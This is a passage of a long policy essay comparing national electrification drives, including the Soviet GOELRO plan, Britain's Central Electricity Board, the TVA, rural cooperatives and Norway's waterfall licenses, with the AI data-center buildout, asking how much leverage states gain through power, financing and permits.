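# What past national electrification drives suggest about state control of the AI compute buildout

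## How power grids work and what an AI data center asks of them

Electrification is the building of power plants and wires to bring electricity to homes, farms and factories. Between about 1900 and 2020, most governments paid for dams and lines, chose sites, set prices, rationed power in shortages and campaigned on the promise of supply. AI companies now need electricity in amounts that only the largest factories used in that period, and similar public bodies decide whether and when they get it. This history therefore has some bearing on how much say over AI a state gains through decisions about electricity supply, and on how fast anyone can build compute, the chips and data centers on which AI models train and run.

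### The grid and who runs it

Power plants generate electricity, high-voltage transmission lines carry it over long distances, and a lower-voltage distribution network delivers it over the last few miles. Most customers connect to the distribution network, but a smelter or an AI data center usually connects directly to the transmission network through its own substation. Electricity is expensive to store in bulk, so grid operators have to match supply to demand second by second.

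Power is the rate at which a customer draws electricity. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion. One gigawatt is roughly the average draw of 800,000 American homes. Energy is power added up over time. A data center that draws 1 GW continuously for a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), because a year has 8,760 hours. Planners size the system for peak demand, because a region can have ample energy over the year and still lack the plants or lines to meet demand on one hot August afternoon.

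Customers do not all reach their peak demand at the same time, which helps grid operators. Because of this "load diversity", customers' individual peaks on a residential line typically add up to 1.4 to 3 times the line's actual peak, according to *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026). A cluster of chips training one AI model lacks this diversity because the chips work in lockstep, and their combined demand can rise or fall by tens or hundreds of megawatts in a second.

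Utilities deliver power to customers. In much of the world, a state-owned utility has run the whole system, from power plants to customers' meters. In the United States, private investors own the utilities that serve most customers, though publicly owned and cooperative utilities are more numerous. Each investor-owned utility holds a monopoly over a territory, and a state commission sets its prices. Customers' bills include a commission-approved return on the utility's investment in plants and wires, known as its rate base. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, except in most of Texas. Regional grid operators, such as PJM in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, run the transmission system and power market for many utilities at once. Phenomenal World's *Governing the Grid* (2026) traces this divided system to a century of half-finished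 reforms. Because authority is split this way, no single American office can approve or reject a data center on behalf of government as a whole.

A new customer joins the grid through interconnection, a process of study, agreement and construction. The applicant names a site, a date and a size. Engineers model whether existing plants and lines could carry the extra demand at peak, even on a day when a major line fails, and list the upgrades needed. The parties agree on who pays, and crews build the upgrades. A large load, often tens of megawatts or more, needs its own study. Each study's result depends on who else is joining, so applicants wait in a queue. The International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports more than 2,500 GW of projects stuck in such queues worldwide. That figure includes power plants and storage as well as large customers,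 and some of the projects will never go ahead.

Once connected, a customer may have firm or non-firm service. Firm service is supply the grid plans to deliver at all times. With non-firm service, the operator may interrupt supply when the grid is short, which is called curtailment. A customer that accepts non-firm service can often connect sooner, because nobody has to build capacity to meet its demand in the worst hours of the year. The IEA estimates that more flexible connections, together with better use of existing lines, could admit up to 1,600 GW of the queue in the near term. If that is roughly right, much of today's shortage is at peak hours.

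### A frontier data center as a customer

Before the AI boom, even the largest data centers typically drew less than 100 MW. Bashir and colleagues put AI training campuses at 300 MW to 10 GW, with some sites of 2 GW already partly running and those at the top of the range still only planned. By their figures, a 10 GW campus would equal 6 percent of peak demand in PJM's territory, 12 percent in Texas and 39 percent in New England, so the burden on the grid depends on where the campus is built.

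These sites are also built quickly by the standards of the power industry, which plans ten or more years ahead. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, estimates that projects in the United States take about 24 months from approval to running chips. The site OpenAI uses at Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025. By December it was running an estimated 100,000 of them, more than 200 MW of computing.

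Several companies usually sit between the power line and the AI model. A utility sells electricity to the data center's owner. The owner leases the building to a cloud company, which fills it with chips and sells computing time to a frontier developer (a company that trains models at or near the most capable level of the day). At Abilene, the builder is Crusoe, the cloud company is Oracle and the developer is OpenAI. At New Carlisle, Indiana, Amazon owns the buildings and runs the cloud, and Anthropic is the developer. Google fills every role except the utility's for much of its own AI work, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues credit it with about a quarter of the world's AI computing power.

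These layers complicate any attempt to govern AI through electricity. The utility's contract is with the site's owner, so a condition on the power supply reaches the AI developer only if leases and cloud contracts pass it on. Crusoe is also more exposed to such conditions than OpenAI, because it cannot move a building out of Texas, while OpenAI can rent elsewhere to the extent that its contracts and the market allow.

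### Demand and spending in late 2026

The world's data centers used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is an average draw of about 55 GW. It is also about 1.7 percent of world electricity use, for which Changemakr Asia's *Global electricity demand set to accelerate through 2027* gives a figure of 28,600 TWh from the IEA's mid-year update. Electricity use grew 17 percent in 2025 across all data centers and 50 percent at AI-focused ones.

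The agency's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects that data centers will use about 1,000 TWh of electricity a year by 2030, double the current level, according to *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026). An earlier projection that year was 950 TWh. Either amount would be around 3 percent of world demand, but the load is concentrated in a few places. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) counts 93 large "AI factories" with a projected combined capacity of around 50 GW. At full capacity, those sites would use about 440 TWh a year, nearly as much as all the world's data centers used in 2025.

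Technology companies' spending has grown faster than the electricity supply. The largest companies' capital spending passed $400 billion in 2025, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, according to the tally of their investor guidance in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). These totals include things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's count of what the same four companies and Oracle have promised to spend on data centers, leases and energy. But money alone does not get chips running. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion in October because other companies were late in delivering capacity to it.

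### What leverage means

Leverage is what a state can make a developer accept by threatening to refuse, delay or withdraw something the developer needs. Suppose a grid connection is worth V to the developer, and its best alternative if the state refuses, such as generating its own power or building elsewhere, is worth O. The developer will accept the state's conditions only if they cost it no more than V − O.

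*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins et al.) models a 100 MW American data center worth roughly $10 billion over its life (V) and estimates that a one-year delay would cost $543 million. If the owner's alternative to a refused connection is an equally good site that opens a year later, the state can extract at most $543 million (V − O), about 5 percent of the project's value. If the alternative is to open on time elsewhere and pay double for electricity, the maximum is $441 million. It approaches the full $10 billion only if the owner has no tolerable alternative.

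Those dollar figures should be read with caution. The model runs mostly on public data, its builders call its conclusions tentative, and companies no longer train frontier models at the 100 MW scale. The builders estimate that opening the largest sites a few months earlier is worth billions of dollars. A developer in a close race may value the time even more, because a better AI model brings in customers and helps build the next one. The ceiling also applies only to what a condition costs the developer, so a reporting duty that costs a few million dollars fits easily under it, whatever the duty is worth to the public.

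The state has this leverage only if the developer believes it would refuse a connection. By refusing, the state usually loses something too, such as tax revenue, construction jobs, a minister's announcement or a place in the AI race. A developer that knows how badly a government wants the project can ignore the threat. The threat is also weak if the law obliges the utility to serve every applicant, if a second agency can overrule the first, or if the public has already paid for a line that will stand idle without this customer. A long queue makes the threat stronger, because the state loses little by turning one applicant away when the next would take the same capacity.

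A government can also bargain by offering speed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that governments able to shorten approval times will have wide freedom to shape their deals. The developer has to believe this offer too, and a ministry that cannot hurry its own grid company cannot make it credibly.

### The historical cases

| Country | Years | Owner | Main customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1906–1917 | Private companies under state license; municipalities | Fertilizer and metal plants; towns |
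| Soviet Union | 1920–1935 | The state | Heavy industry; cities |
| South Africa | 1923–1948 | A state company and a private one | Gold mines; railways |
| Ireland | 1925–1970s | State-owned Electricity Supply Board | Towns, later farms |
| Britain | 1926–1948 | Public board for the national grid; companies and councils for the rest | Towns; industry |
| United States: Tennessee Valley Authority | 1933–1950s | Federal corporation | Households through local distributors; aluminum and nuclear weapons plants |
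| United States: Rural Electrification Administration | 1935–1950s | Cooperatives with federal loans | Farms |
| United States: Bonneville Power Administration | 1937–1970s | Federal government | Public utilities; aluminum smelters |
| Canada: Quebec | 1944–1980s | Provincial company; smelters with their own dams | Households; aluminum and paper mills |
| France | 1946–1990s | State-owned Électricité de France | The whole country |
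| India | 1948–2019 | Mostly state governments' electricity boards and their successors | Industry; irrigation pumps; households |
| China | 1949–2015 | The state; local collectives | Industry and cities, later villages |
| Ghana | 1961–1967 | State-owned dam; American-owned smelter | One aluminum smelter; towns |
| South Africa | 1994–1999 | State-owned Eskom; municipalities | Poor households |

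This table covers two kinds of electrification. Household electrification, as in rural Ireland or on American farms, means running wire to many customers who each use little power. The lines lose money at first, so the main problem is who pays for them, and the customers have almost no bargaining power because a farm cannot move to a cheaper grid. Supplying strategic industry means serving a few very large users. Phenomenal World describes them as "anchor" demand because a smelter's promise to buy power justified the cost of the power plant. Such a customer can negotiate its own contract and credibly threaten to go elsewhere.

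Data centers usually resemble the industrial cases. Bashir and colleagues name aluminum smelters and semiconductor plants as the closest precedents, which draw several hundred megawatts each and, in rare cases, up to 2.4 GW. The household cases still matter because households vote and may have to pay for wires that a data center needs.

Electricity prices matter less to a data center than to an aluminum smelter. Electricity is commonly around a third of the cost of making aluminum, so governments attracted smelters with cheap power and could put pressure on them by raising its price. In the Carnegie model, doubling the price of electricity removes only about 4 percent of a data center's lifetime value, less than a one-year delay removes. Governments are therefore more likely to bargain with data centers over when they get power than over the rate, which was the main issue with smelters. Data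 centers also employ far fewer people than steel mills did, which should make refusing one politically easier.

Most of the famous cases are successes, and they are famous partly for that reason, so reasoning from them can make building ahead of demand look safer than it is. *The Last Great Electrical Buildout and Our Future* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, takes the United States in the 1950s as its guide. Generating capacity grew 9.5 percent a year while real prices fell, and the essay concludes that good policy could bring something close to that result again. But fuel was very cheap then and power plants kept getting more efficient, as the essay notes. Demand also grew as expected. Two decades later, utilities in Washington State started five nuclear plants to meet growth in demand that never came. They finished one, and in 1983 their joint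 agency defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds.

The fourteen cases are also too few to rule out exceptions, even if all of them showed the same pattern. If one country in ten were an exception, a random draw of fourteen would still miss every exception 23 percent of the time. Claims about smelters rest on perhaps four cases, and a random draw of four would miss every exception about as often if three countries in ten were exceptions. The cases are not random draws, either. India and Ghana both borrowed from the Tennessee Valley Authority, so their experience is not fully independent of it. A pattern in this record deserves more weight when the documents show why officials and companies acted as they did, and when the same reasons apply to a data center.

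## Who paid for electrification and who ended up owning it

Governments that paid for electrification did not always end up owning it. The Soviet Union built power stations out of its state budget and owned them. Britain set up a public board in 1926 to direct power stations that belonged to companies and town councils, and took ownership only two decades later. The United States ran its own power company in the Tennessee Valley and lent money to farmer-owned cooperatives elsewhere. A government that lends money for AI data centers can usually enforce only what is in the loan contract, while the owner decides who uses them and on what terms.

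The record supports only part of the prediction these cases suggest, that states gain ownership where private investors refuse to build, go bankrupt, or leave behind a system too fragmented to work well.

### The Soviet plan of 1920

In February 1920 the Bolshevik government announced a State Commission for the Electrification of Russia (GOELRO), as von Geldern recounts in *Electrification of the Countryside*. By December its engineers had written a plan of more than 500 pages. They gave top priority to 30 regional stations with a combined capacity of 1,750 MW, about five times what the country had before the First World War, and allowed roughly ten years for the work, according to Coopersmith's *The Electrification of Russia, 1880-1926* (1992). An official 1928 account by the Soviet Union Information Bureau gives the goal as 1,000 MW over 10 to 15 years. That version makes slow progress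 look better, and Coopersmith worked from the text of the plan, so his higher figure is probably right.

The Soviet state had nationalized the large power stations after the revolution, but it lacked the money to build more. GOELRO's planners expected the reconstruction program, including railways and factories, to cost 18 billion gold rubles over the decade, with only 1.2 billion going directly to electrification. They hoped that exports would pay for two-thirds of the program and that foreign loans and concessions would fill a gap of 6 to 7 billion. But the government had repudiated the tsar's debts and seized foreign companies' property, and foreign investors mostly stayed away. The state's investment in electrification was less than half what the plan assumed.

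In June 1921 the government halted work on every regional station that did not promise quick results. At the end of 1926, six years into the plan, seven stations were running with a combined capacity of 164 MW, less than a tenth of the goal. Although the state owned the stations, it still depended on foreign companies for equipment. Six of the seven relied on imported boilers, turbines or generators from firms such as AEG, Vickers and Brown Boveri, and the seventh used machinery from an older Russian plant.

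Ownership did let Moscow decide where the money went. Of the 258 million rubles that went directly into utilities from 1920 to 1926, 89 percent went to regional stations. The Volkhov hydroelectric station near Leningrad cost 93 million rubles and provided 54 MW, at about 2.5 times the cost per megawatt of stations that burned fuel. It opened three years late. At a conference in 1924, local utilities asked the government to fund small stations that could serve customers sooner, but the central planners kept favoring regional stations. They also denied factories the right to build or enlarge their own power plants, to preserve a market for the regional stations. The oil city of Baku, which got no regional station, generated more electricity than Leningrad until 1927.

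The Soviet Union reached 1,750 MW during the five-year plan of 1928–1932, after sharply raising spending on electrification. It relied on much larger stations in a few industrial areas instead of the 30 originally planned. The Kashira station near Moscow, for example, grew from 12 MW in 1928 to 186 MW in 1932. Twelve years was a respectable time for such a poor country. Nobody can say how much sooner the stations would have opened with the foreign loans the planners had counted on.

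### Britain directed its power stations before it owned them

In the early 1920s, hundreds of private companies and town councils sold electricity in Britain. Most ran their own small stations, and each kept spare generating capacity for breakdowns because it could not draw power from its neighbors. A 1919 law created a regulator, but opposition in the House of Lords left it with very little power, according to *Principles for the formulation of policy for the Electricity System*, a paper from the Scottish engineering institution IESIS. Parliament tried again with the Electricity (Supply) Act of 1926, which set up the Central Electricity Board.

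The Board was a public corporation with a chairman and seven other members, according to Grace's Guide, an industrial history site. It raised money by selling its own stock to investors, built a national transmission network, and paid the investors from its charges for electricity. It did not pay for the power stations, which stayed with their existing owners. According to the Science Museum Group's *Central Electricity Board 1926*, the Board selected the efficient stations, directed how they ran, bought their output and sold it wholesale to local distributors.

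The grid reached most of Britain by 1934. By 1938, spare generating plant had fallen from 80 percent to about 15 percent, according to IESIS. If those are margins over peak demand, a region with a 100 MW peak would have needed 180 MW of plant before the grid and 115 MW afterwards, making more than a third of the old capacity unnecessary. The reduction did not involve any change in who owned the plant.

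But the 1926 Act left local distribution alone. In the late 1930s more than 500 suppliers still set their own prices, and many used different voltages. A 1937 government white paper proposed combining them into larger units, but many owners resisted, and war came before Parliament acted. The Labour Party won the 1945 election on a promise of public ownership of fuel and power. It argued that a single owner would cut waste and lower prices, and also favored public ownership of basic industries on principle. The Electricity Act of 1947 transferred the industry to the state on April 1, 1948.

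Company shareholders received government-guaranteed stock in amounts based on the past stock exchange prices of their shares. Town councils did worse, because the state took over the debts on their electricity systems but paid them little more, on the grounds that the property was only passing from one public owner to another. A council that had already paid off its power station therefore got almost nothing for it.

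Nationalization changed less at first than either side had expected. The new authorities took about a decade to complete their predecessors' plans, according to a history of British electrification from the University of Guelph (2024). The change was also not permanent. When the 1989 Electricity Act took effect in March 1990, the government split the state generating company for England and Wales into a grid company and two generation companies for sale to private shareholders, according to the Science Museum Group's *Central Electricity Generating Board*.

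### The Tennessee Valley Authority and its private rival

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 as a federal corporation to modernize one of the poorest regions in the country. It took land for reservoirs, built dams, roads and a navigation canal, and sold most of its electricity at reduced rates to city utilities and cooperatives. In *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push* (2013), Kline and Moretti put federal appropriations to the TVA at about $20 billion between 1934 and 2000, in 2000 dollars. Nearly three-quarters of that came between 1940 and 1958. Since 1959, federal law has required the TVA's power business to finance itself.

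Private companies already served the valley's towns. The largest in Tennessee, the Tennessee Electric Power Company, belonged to Commonwealth & Southern, a holding company run by Wendell Willkie. The companies and their investors argued in court that the federal government had no constitutional power to sell electricity in competition with them. In *Ashwander v. TVA* (1936), the Supreme Court allowed the TVA to sell power from a dam that the government had begun during the First World War, but it did not rule on the rest of the program. A group of companies then brought a broader suit, and a court order held up the TVA's expansion for several months. In January 1939 the Supreme Court ruled that the companies had no standing to sue, because their franchises gave them no legal right to be free of competition.

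By then Willkie's alternative to selling was poor. Another New Deal agency was offering cities grants and cheap loans to build distribution lines alongside a private company's, and those cities could then buy their power from the TVA. If Willkie had refused to sell, the Tennessee company might have lost its customers to the city systems. In August 1939 he sold the company's electric system for about $78 million. The TVA took the power plants and main lines, and local public distributors took most of the rest. The price was negotiated, but the government had financed the competition that made Willkie willing to sell.

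### Loans to farmers' cooperatives

In 1930 only about 10 percent of American farms had electricity. President Franklin Roosevelt set up the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) in May 1935 to lend money for rural lines, and its first head, Morris Cooke, hoped private utilities would build them. They mostly declined. They estimated that a rural line would cost at least $1,356 a mile, according to the magazine Asterisk, and a mile of line might reach only a handful of homes. They also expected to lose money at the low rates the REA required. State laws often kept city utilities from building far beyond the city limits. Cooke turned to cooperatives, which farmers already used to buy equipment and sell milk, and they received 90 percent of the money.

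*Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback, 2013) reports that the loans ran for 25 years at between 2.69 and 3 percent interest, when similar private loans cost about 6 percent. (Asterisk gives 20 years at 2.88 percent.) A typical loan of $230,000 paid for 250 miles of line to about 800 customers, or $920 a mile and a little under $290 a customer. Kitchens and Fishback calculate that the low interest on such a loan was worth $43,389, or 19 percent of the amount borrowed, to a cooperative that could otherwise have borrowed at 5 percent.

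The farmers owned the lines, but the REA had a good deal of control as their lender. It checked the engineering plans, approved the managers and trained the bookkeepers. It also turned down projects whose wholesale power cost too much, because power made up about three-quarters of a cooperative's payments. If no supplier would sell at around one cent per kilowatt-hour, the REA could lend the cooperative money for a generating plant instead. Only 3.7 percent of the loans went to generating plants, but the possibility of such a loan presumably helped cooperatives bargain with the utilities that supplied them.

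The number of farms with electricity more than doubled in five years. By 1940, lines financed by the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) reached over 956,000 farms, and by 1950 more than 90 percent of American farms had power. REA engineers cut the cost of lines to $850 a mile by standardizing them and spacing the poles farther apart. At the end of 1942, only 3 percent of borrowers were behind on interest and 0.7 percent on principal, and over half of the loans were being repaid early.

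The same line could lose money for a utility and still cover its costs for a cooperative, so the utilities had not necessarily misjudged the business. A cooperative had no shareholders to pay, and it had a cheap loan and free engineering advice. Some of its members paid their dues in labor.

### What the public money achieved

Kline and Moretti compared the TVA's 163 counties with similar counties elsewhere from 1940 to 2000. Their most persuasive comparison uses places that might have had their own TVA, under six other regional authorities that Congress considered but never approved, largely because of political infighting. After adjustment for differences in 1920 and 1930, the TVA counties were not growing noticeably faster or slower than the comparison counties before the program took hold.

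Between 1940 and 1960, manufacturing employment in the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) region grew 10 to 12 percentage points faster per decade than in comparison counties, and farm employment grew 11 to 12 points faster. After the subsidies ended, the gains in farm employment disappeared, while manufacturing kept growing faster than elsewhere for another forty years. Kline and Moretti estimate benefits to the country of $23.8 billion against costs of $17.3 billion.

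All of that net benefit came from the infrastructure itself, which made factories more productive. Factories also gained from being near one another, but Kline and Moretti found that equal losses elsewhere cancelled out those gains nationally. This is discouraging for American states now competing to attract data centers, because a state can gain a lot by drawing industry away from another while the country gains nothing.

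Kitchens and Fishback compared how farming changed between about 1930 and 1940 in 1,377 mostly rural counties, according to how much the REA had lent per farm. They adjusted for other New Deal spending and for distance to existing power lines, because the REA preferred places close to them. As a check, they looked for the same pattern in the 1920s, before the REA existed, and did not find it.

The average loan, $77 per farm in 1967 dollars, raised the value of a farm's output by about 5 percent. With the loans, output per farm fell by 5 percent over the Depression decade instead of about 10, and the value of farmland and buildings per acre fell by about 16 percent instead of 20. The loans also account for about 13 percent of the fall in infant mortality in the counties that received them, but they had little effect on manufacturing.

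These studies are good evidence that public money for electricity can pay off, but much weaker evidence for public ownership, since neither compares a public owner with a private company that received the same subsidy. The TVA results cover roads, flood control and a canal as well as electricity. Kline and Moretti cite work by Kitchens that found that TVA power contracts had only a limited effect on manufacturing, and they warn that the program's net benefit probably depended on conditions particular to the 1930s.

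### Where governments became owners

| Case | What private investors did | Who owned the system afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet regional stations | Stayed away after the state seized foreign property | The state |
| Britain | Built alongside town councils, in hundreds of separate systems | The original owners until 1948, then the state |
| Tennessee Valley | Served the towns and sued to keep out the TVA | A federal corporation and local public distributors |
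| Rural United States | Mostly declined to build | Mainly farmers' cooperatives |
| American cities in the 1930s | Kept supplying power while several indebted holding companies collapsed | Mostly private utilities |

Britain fits the prediction best, though fragmentation alone did not bring nationalization. Fragmentation was plainly a problem by 1919, but the state took over only when a party that believed in public ownership won a large majority. In rural America, the government provided money because private companies would not, but the farmers became the owners. The TVA goes against the prediction because the government displaced private companies that were willing to serve the valley's towns. The order was reversed in the Soviet Union, where the state took ownership first and thereby drove private money away.

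The collapse of several American holding companies in the early 1930s is a counterexample. Shareholders lost their savings, but the power stations kept running, and most stayed in private hands under stricter regulation. When an investor fails, somebody else will usually buy a working power station for less than it cost to build.

A narrower prediction fits all five cases. When private investors refuse to build something the public badly wants, public money tends to follow. Public ownership also requires a government that wants to own the asset, and it is much less likely if another private buyer or a cooperative is ready to own it.

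### Public money in the AI buildout

AI companies have so far had little trouble finding private money. The TVA received $20 billion in federal appropriations over 66 years, or about $37 billion in today's prices. That is less than three weeks of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend in 2026 from their own income and borrowing. The REA's early loans equaled about 0.3 percent of US GDP. A program of the same relative size would now cost about $90 billion, or about an eighth of the four companies' planned spending this year.

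The US government has nevertheless offered to help. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, told the Commerce Department to launch a financial support initiative that could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and promises to buy a project's output. A data center can qualify if it needs more than 100 MW of new power or if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million. The order does not require recipients to give the government an ownership stake or to give other users access. It also presumes that the government has no substantial control over a project when federal aid covers less than half the cost, so such aid does not by itself trigger a federal environmental review. The REA's loans, by contrast, gave it a say over rates, engineering and management.

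In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested a government guarantee "that allows the financing to happen", as quoted in Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025). After an angry reaction online, Friar recast the remark as a call for government and industry each to play their part. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that OpenAI did not want guarantees for its data centers, but that it might make sense for governments to build and own computing capacity. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, saying other companies would replace any that failed.

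The longer a cheap loan lasts, the more a government could demand in return for it. Cutting the interest rate on a 25-year REA loan from 5 to 3 percent was worth 19 percent of the principal to the borrower. On a five-year loan, closer to the useful life of an AI chip, the same cut is worth about 5 percent. A developer that could borrow privately would reject any conditions that cost it more than that. Power plants and transmission lines last for decades, so cheap public loans for them would give a government considerably more leverage than cheap loans for chips.

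Governments can also take shares in companies. In August 2025 the US government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, mostly by converting grants it had already promised. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The public may profit if the shares rise, but the stake gives the government less say over Intel's business than Britain's electricity board had over power stations it did not own.

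State money plays a larger part in the Gulf. MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, was among the first investors in Stargate, the data center venture that OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced in January 2025. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, a company set up to build data centers and AI models. These governments are investing because they have capital and want an AI industry, not because private investors have refused to build. Like the Soviet Union in the 1920s, they depend on imported equipment. The best AI chips are American designs that need US export licenses, so the US government retains some control over data centers that Gulf states own.

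Elsewhere, publicly owned compute is mostly for researchers. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, about a twentieth of the number running at OpenAI's Abilene site by the end of that year. The European Commission has proposed "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each, funded with public and private money. A 2025 California law set up a group to design a public computing cloud called CalCompute, but left its funding to later budgets. None of these would by itself give a government control over a frontier developer, because the developer would keep using its own data centers.

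### Should the public own compute?

Supporters of public ownership argue that whoever takes the risk should share in the rewards. Brookings makes a version of this case from nineteenth-century American railroads. Congress gave the companies land and 30-year loans and secured low rates for the government's own freight, but did little for farmers in towns with only one line. Railroads charged some of these farmers up to twice as much per unit of weight for a short haul as for a longer one on a route with competition. Congress did not create a regulator until 1887. Brookings concludes that AI infrastructure built with public support should be open to all users on fair terms.

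The principle is reasonable, but the argument for it is partly mistaken because Brookings treats computing capacity as something people can share without using it up, like data or an algorithm. A chip training one company's model cannot train another's at the same time. Open access would therefore need rules about who goes first, and those rules would be hard to write fairly when every developer wants the newest chips.

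Public ownership would solve some problems that a loan contract cannot, because an owner can change the rules when circumstances change, while a lender has to foresee those changes. A loan signed in 2026 may still be running when AI models can do things that nobody thought to write conditions for. A public owner could see how developers use its machines, reserve computing time for safety research, and refuse a customer without first proving a breach of contract. It could also accept a lower return than private investors do, and it might avoid duplicated capacity, as the British board did when it pooled the country's spare power stations.

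Soviet officials put 41 percent of their spending on regional power stations into the Volkhov dam, which supplied only a third of the capacity. A dam made some sense because it needed no fuel, and Leningrad had depended on British coal, which had become politically unacceptable. But the project was also a favorite symbol of the new order, and local utilities could not stop it. A government that owned data centers would face similar pressure to put them in important districts or to keep funding a prestigious site after its technology was outdated. Such mistakes would be costlier with chips than with dams, because chips lose most of their value within a few years.

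Public ownership can also make a government a worse regulator. The Soviet authorities kept factories from generating their own power so that state plants would have customers. A state that relied on revenue from AI data centers would have a reason to restrict private competitors and might be slow to shut down a dangerous model that was making it money. Keeping the owner and the regulator in separate agencies would help, though both would still answer to a government that wanted the revenue.

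Governments may be able to get much of the benefit without ownership. Britain's board greatly reduced the need for spare generating plant while others owned the power stations. But a law gave the board authority over those stations, and American agencies have no comparable power over data centers. If a government can pass such a law, directing private owners looks better than ownership because it costs less and leaves private investors with the risk that chips become obsolete. Otherwise, the government may have to own some compute to guarantee its access.

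### Does the financing strain of late 2026 bring public ownership closer?

By October 2026, data center spending had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, according to Stanciuc's article on Big Tech's $3 trillion of commitments. They had to draw on savings or borrow to cover the shortfall. AI shares then fell sharply in November. Companies without a large existing business, such as OpenAI and the smaller cloud firms that build for it, are more exposed because they depend on investors to keep funding capacity before the revenue arrives.

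So far private lenders are charging more, but they are far from refusing to lend. Higher rates make government support more valuable. If a weaker company had to pay 10 percent on a five-year loan and the government offered 5, the lower rate would be worth about 11 percent of the principal, more than twice as much as in the earlier example. If nobody else would lend at all, the government could ask for almost anything, including shares. A financial crisis would give a state more leverage over developers than it would probably have in good times, if it had decided in advance what to ask for.

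Even then, public ownership of data centers is unlikely in the United States. If a developer failed, Google, Microsoft or Amazon would probably want to buy its chips and power supply at a discount, much as private owners kept most of the power stations in the 1930s. The British argument about fragmentation applies better to the American grid, with its many utilities and overlapping regulators, than to computing capacity, most of which already belongs to a few very large companies. If the AI buildout leads the federal government to own anything new, power plants and transmission lines are better candidates than data centers. They last longer, many customers can use them, and private companies have more trouble building them across state borders.

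The narrower prediction would be wrong if a government that had shown no earlier wish to own compute took control of a healthy frontier developer's data centers while private investors were still eager to pay for them. It would also be weakened if a large developer collapsed, no private buyer appeared, and a government that had said it wanted public compute left the machines idle.

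## Land, water rights and building permits

A government can decide whether anyone may build a power station, even if it neither pays for the station nor wants to own it. Dams need land and rights to a river, data centers need land and usually water, and both need permits. Officials who can refuse permission can also attach conditions to it. The license or lease puts those conditions in writing, so both sides know what they are.

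The historical record suggests that governments set their clearest written conditions when they approve sites. For AI data centers, though, many authorities each hold part of this power, and most of them care mainly about land, water and electricity bills. A new government can also undo much of what the last one asked for.

### Norway's waterfall licenses

In Norway, whoever owned a riverbank also owned the right to use the falling water. That right was worth little until about 1900, when hydroelectricity became cheap enough for making carbide and fertilizer. Speculators and foreign companies then began buying waterfalls from farmers. An 1888 law required foreigners to get permission before buying real estate, but a foreign-owned company with a Norwegian board could avoid it. By a common estimate, foreigners owned about three-quarters of the developed waterfalls in 1906, a year after Norway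 left its union with Sweden.

In April 1906 Norway's parliament passed a stopgap law so hurriedly that Norwegians called it the panic law. It required foreigners and limited companies to get a license to acquire a waterfall. Johan Castberg, the justice minister, pushed a fuller act through parliament in 1909. It let companies use a waterfall for 60 to 80 years, and a 1917 act cut the maximum to 60. When the term ended, the waterfall, dams, tunnels and power station passed to the state without payment, an arrangement called reversion. The company kept its factory but lost the power supply it had built the factory to use. Municipalities could hold licenses with no end date.

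Before reversion, the license also required a company to start and finish building by set dates, prefer Norwegian workers and materials, provide for its workers' housing, and pay an annual fee based on the waterfall's power. The company needed the government's consent to transfer the license or to join other producers in pushing up the price of electricity. Under the 1917 act, the government could reserve up to 10 percent of the power for nearby municipalities and 5 percent for itself.

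Foreign investors objected, but many kept building. Norsk Hydro, a fertilizer company founded in 1905 with mostly Swedish and French money, opened the 108 MW Vemork station in 1911, then the largest hydroelectric plant in the world. Companies that had bought their waterfalls before 1906 did best, because they generally kept them with no end date. Opponents of reversion argued in court that it took property without compensation, but a divided Supreme Court upheld it in 1918.

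Investors could accept reversion partly because a loss 60 years away costs very little today. If a power station earns the same amount every year forever, its earnings after year 60 make up about 5 percent of its value on opening day at 5 percent interest, and about 1 percent at 8 percent interest. The state could therefore ask for the whole plant in the end without using much of its leverage. The duties that applied from the first year probably cost investors more. Opponents warned that the laws would drive capital away, and foreign investment did weaken after the First World War, but demand for power also fell, so the effect of the laws is hard to isolate.

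A century later, reversion was still changing who owned Norwegian dams. In 2007 the court of the European Free Trade Association ruled that Norway could not put time limits on private licenses while giving public owners permanent ones. Norway responded by reserving new licenses for companies that were at least two-thirds publicly owned. Norsk Hydro's license for its Røldal-Suldal plants was due to expire in 2022, so the company put the plants into a joint venture with Lyse, a municipally owned utility, which took about 74 percent.

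For a data center, the same clause would make more sense for the substation or the on-site power plant than for the short-lived chips.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority took land for itself

Norway used its control of sites to bargain with private builders. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) was building its own dams, so it used that control to move people off the land. The 1933 act that created the TVA let it force owners to sell. Its appraisers made each owner a single, non-negotiable offer. If the owner refused, three commissioners set the price without a jury.

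The TVA acquired about 153,000 acres for Norris Dam, its first, and moved roughly 3,000 families. The land covered more than four times the area of the full reservoir. The TVA paid landowners in cash but paid nothing to tenant farmers, who had no land to sell and received only some advice about finding another farm. It closed the dam's gates in March 1936, less than three years after Congress created the agency. By the mid-1940s the TVA had displaced well over 10,000 families.

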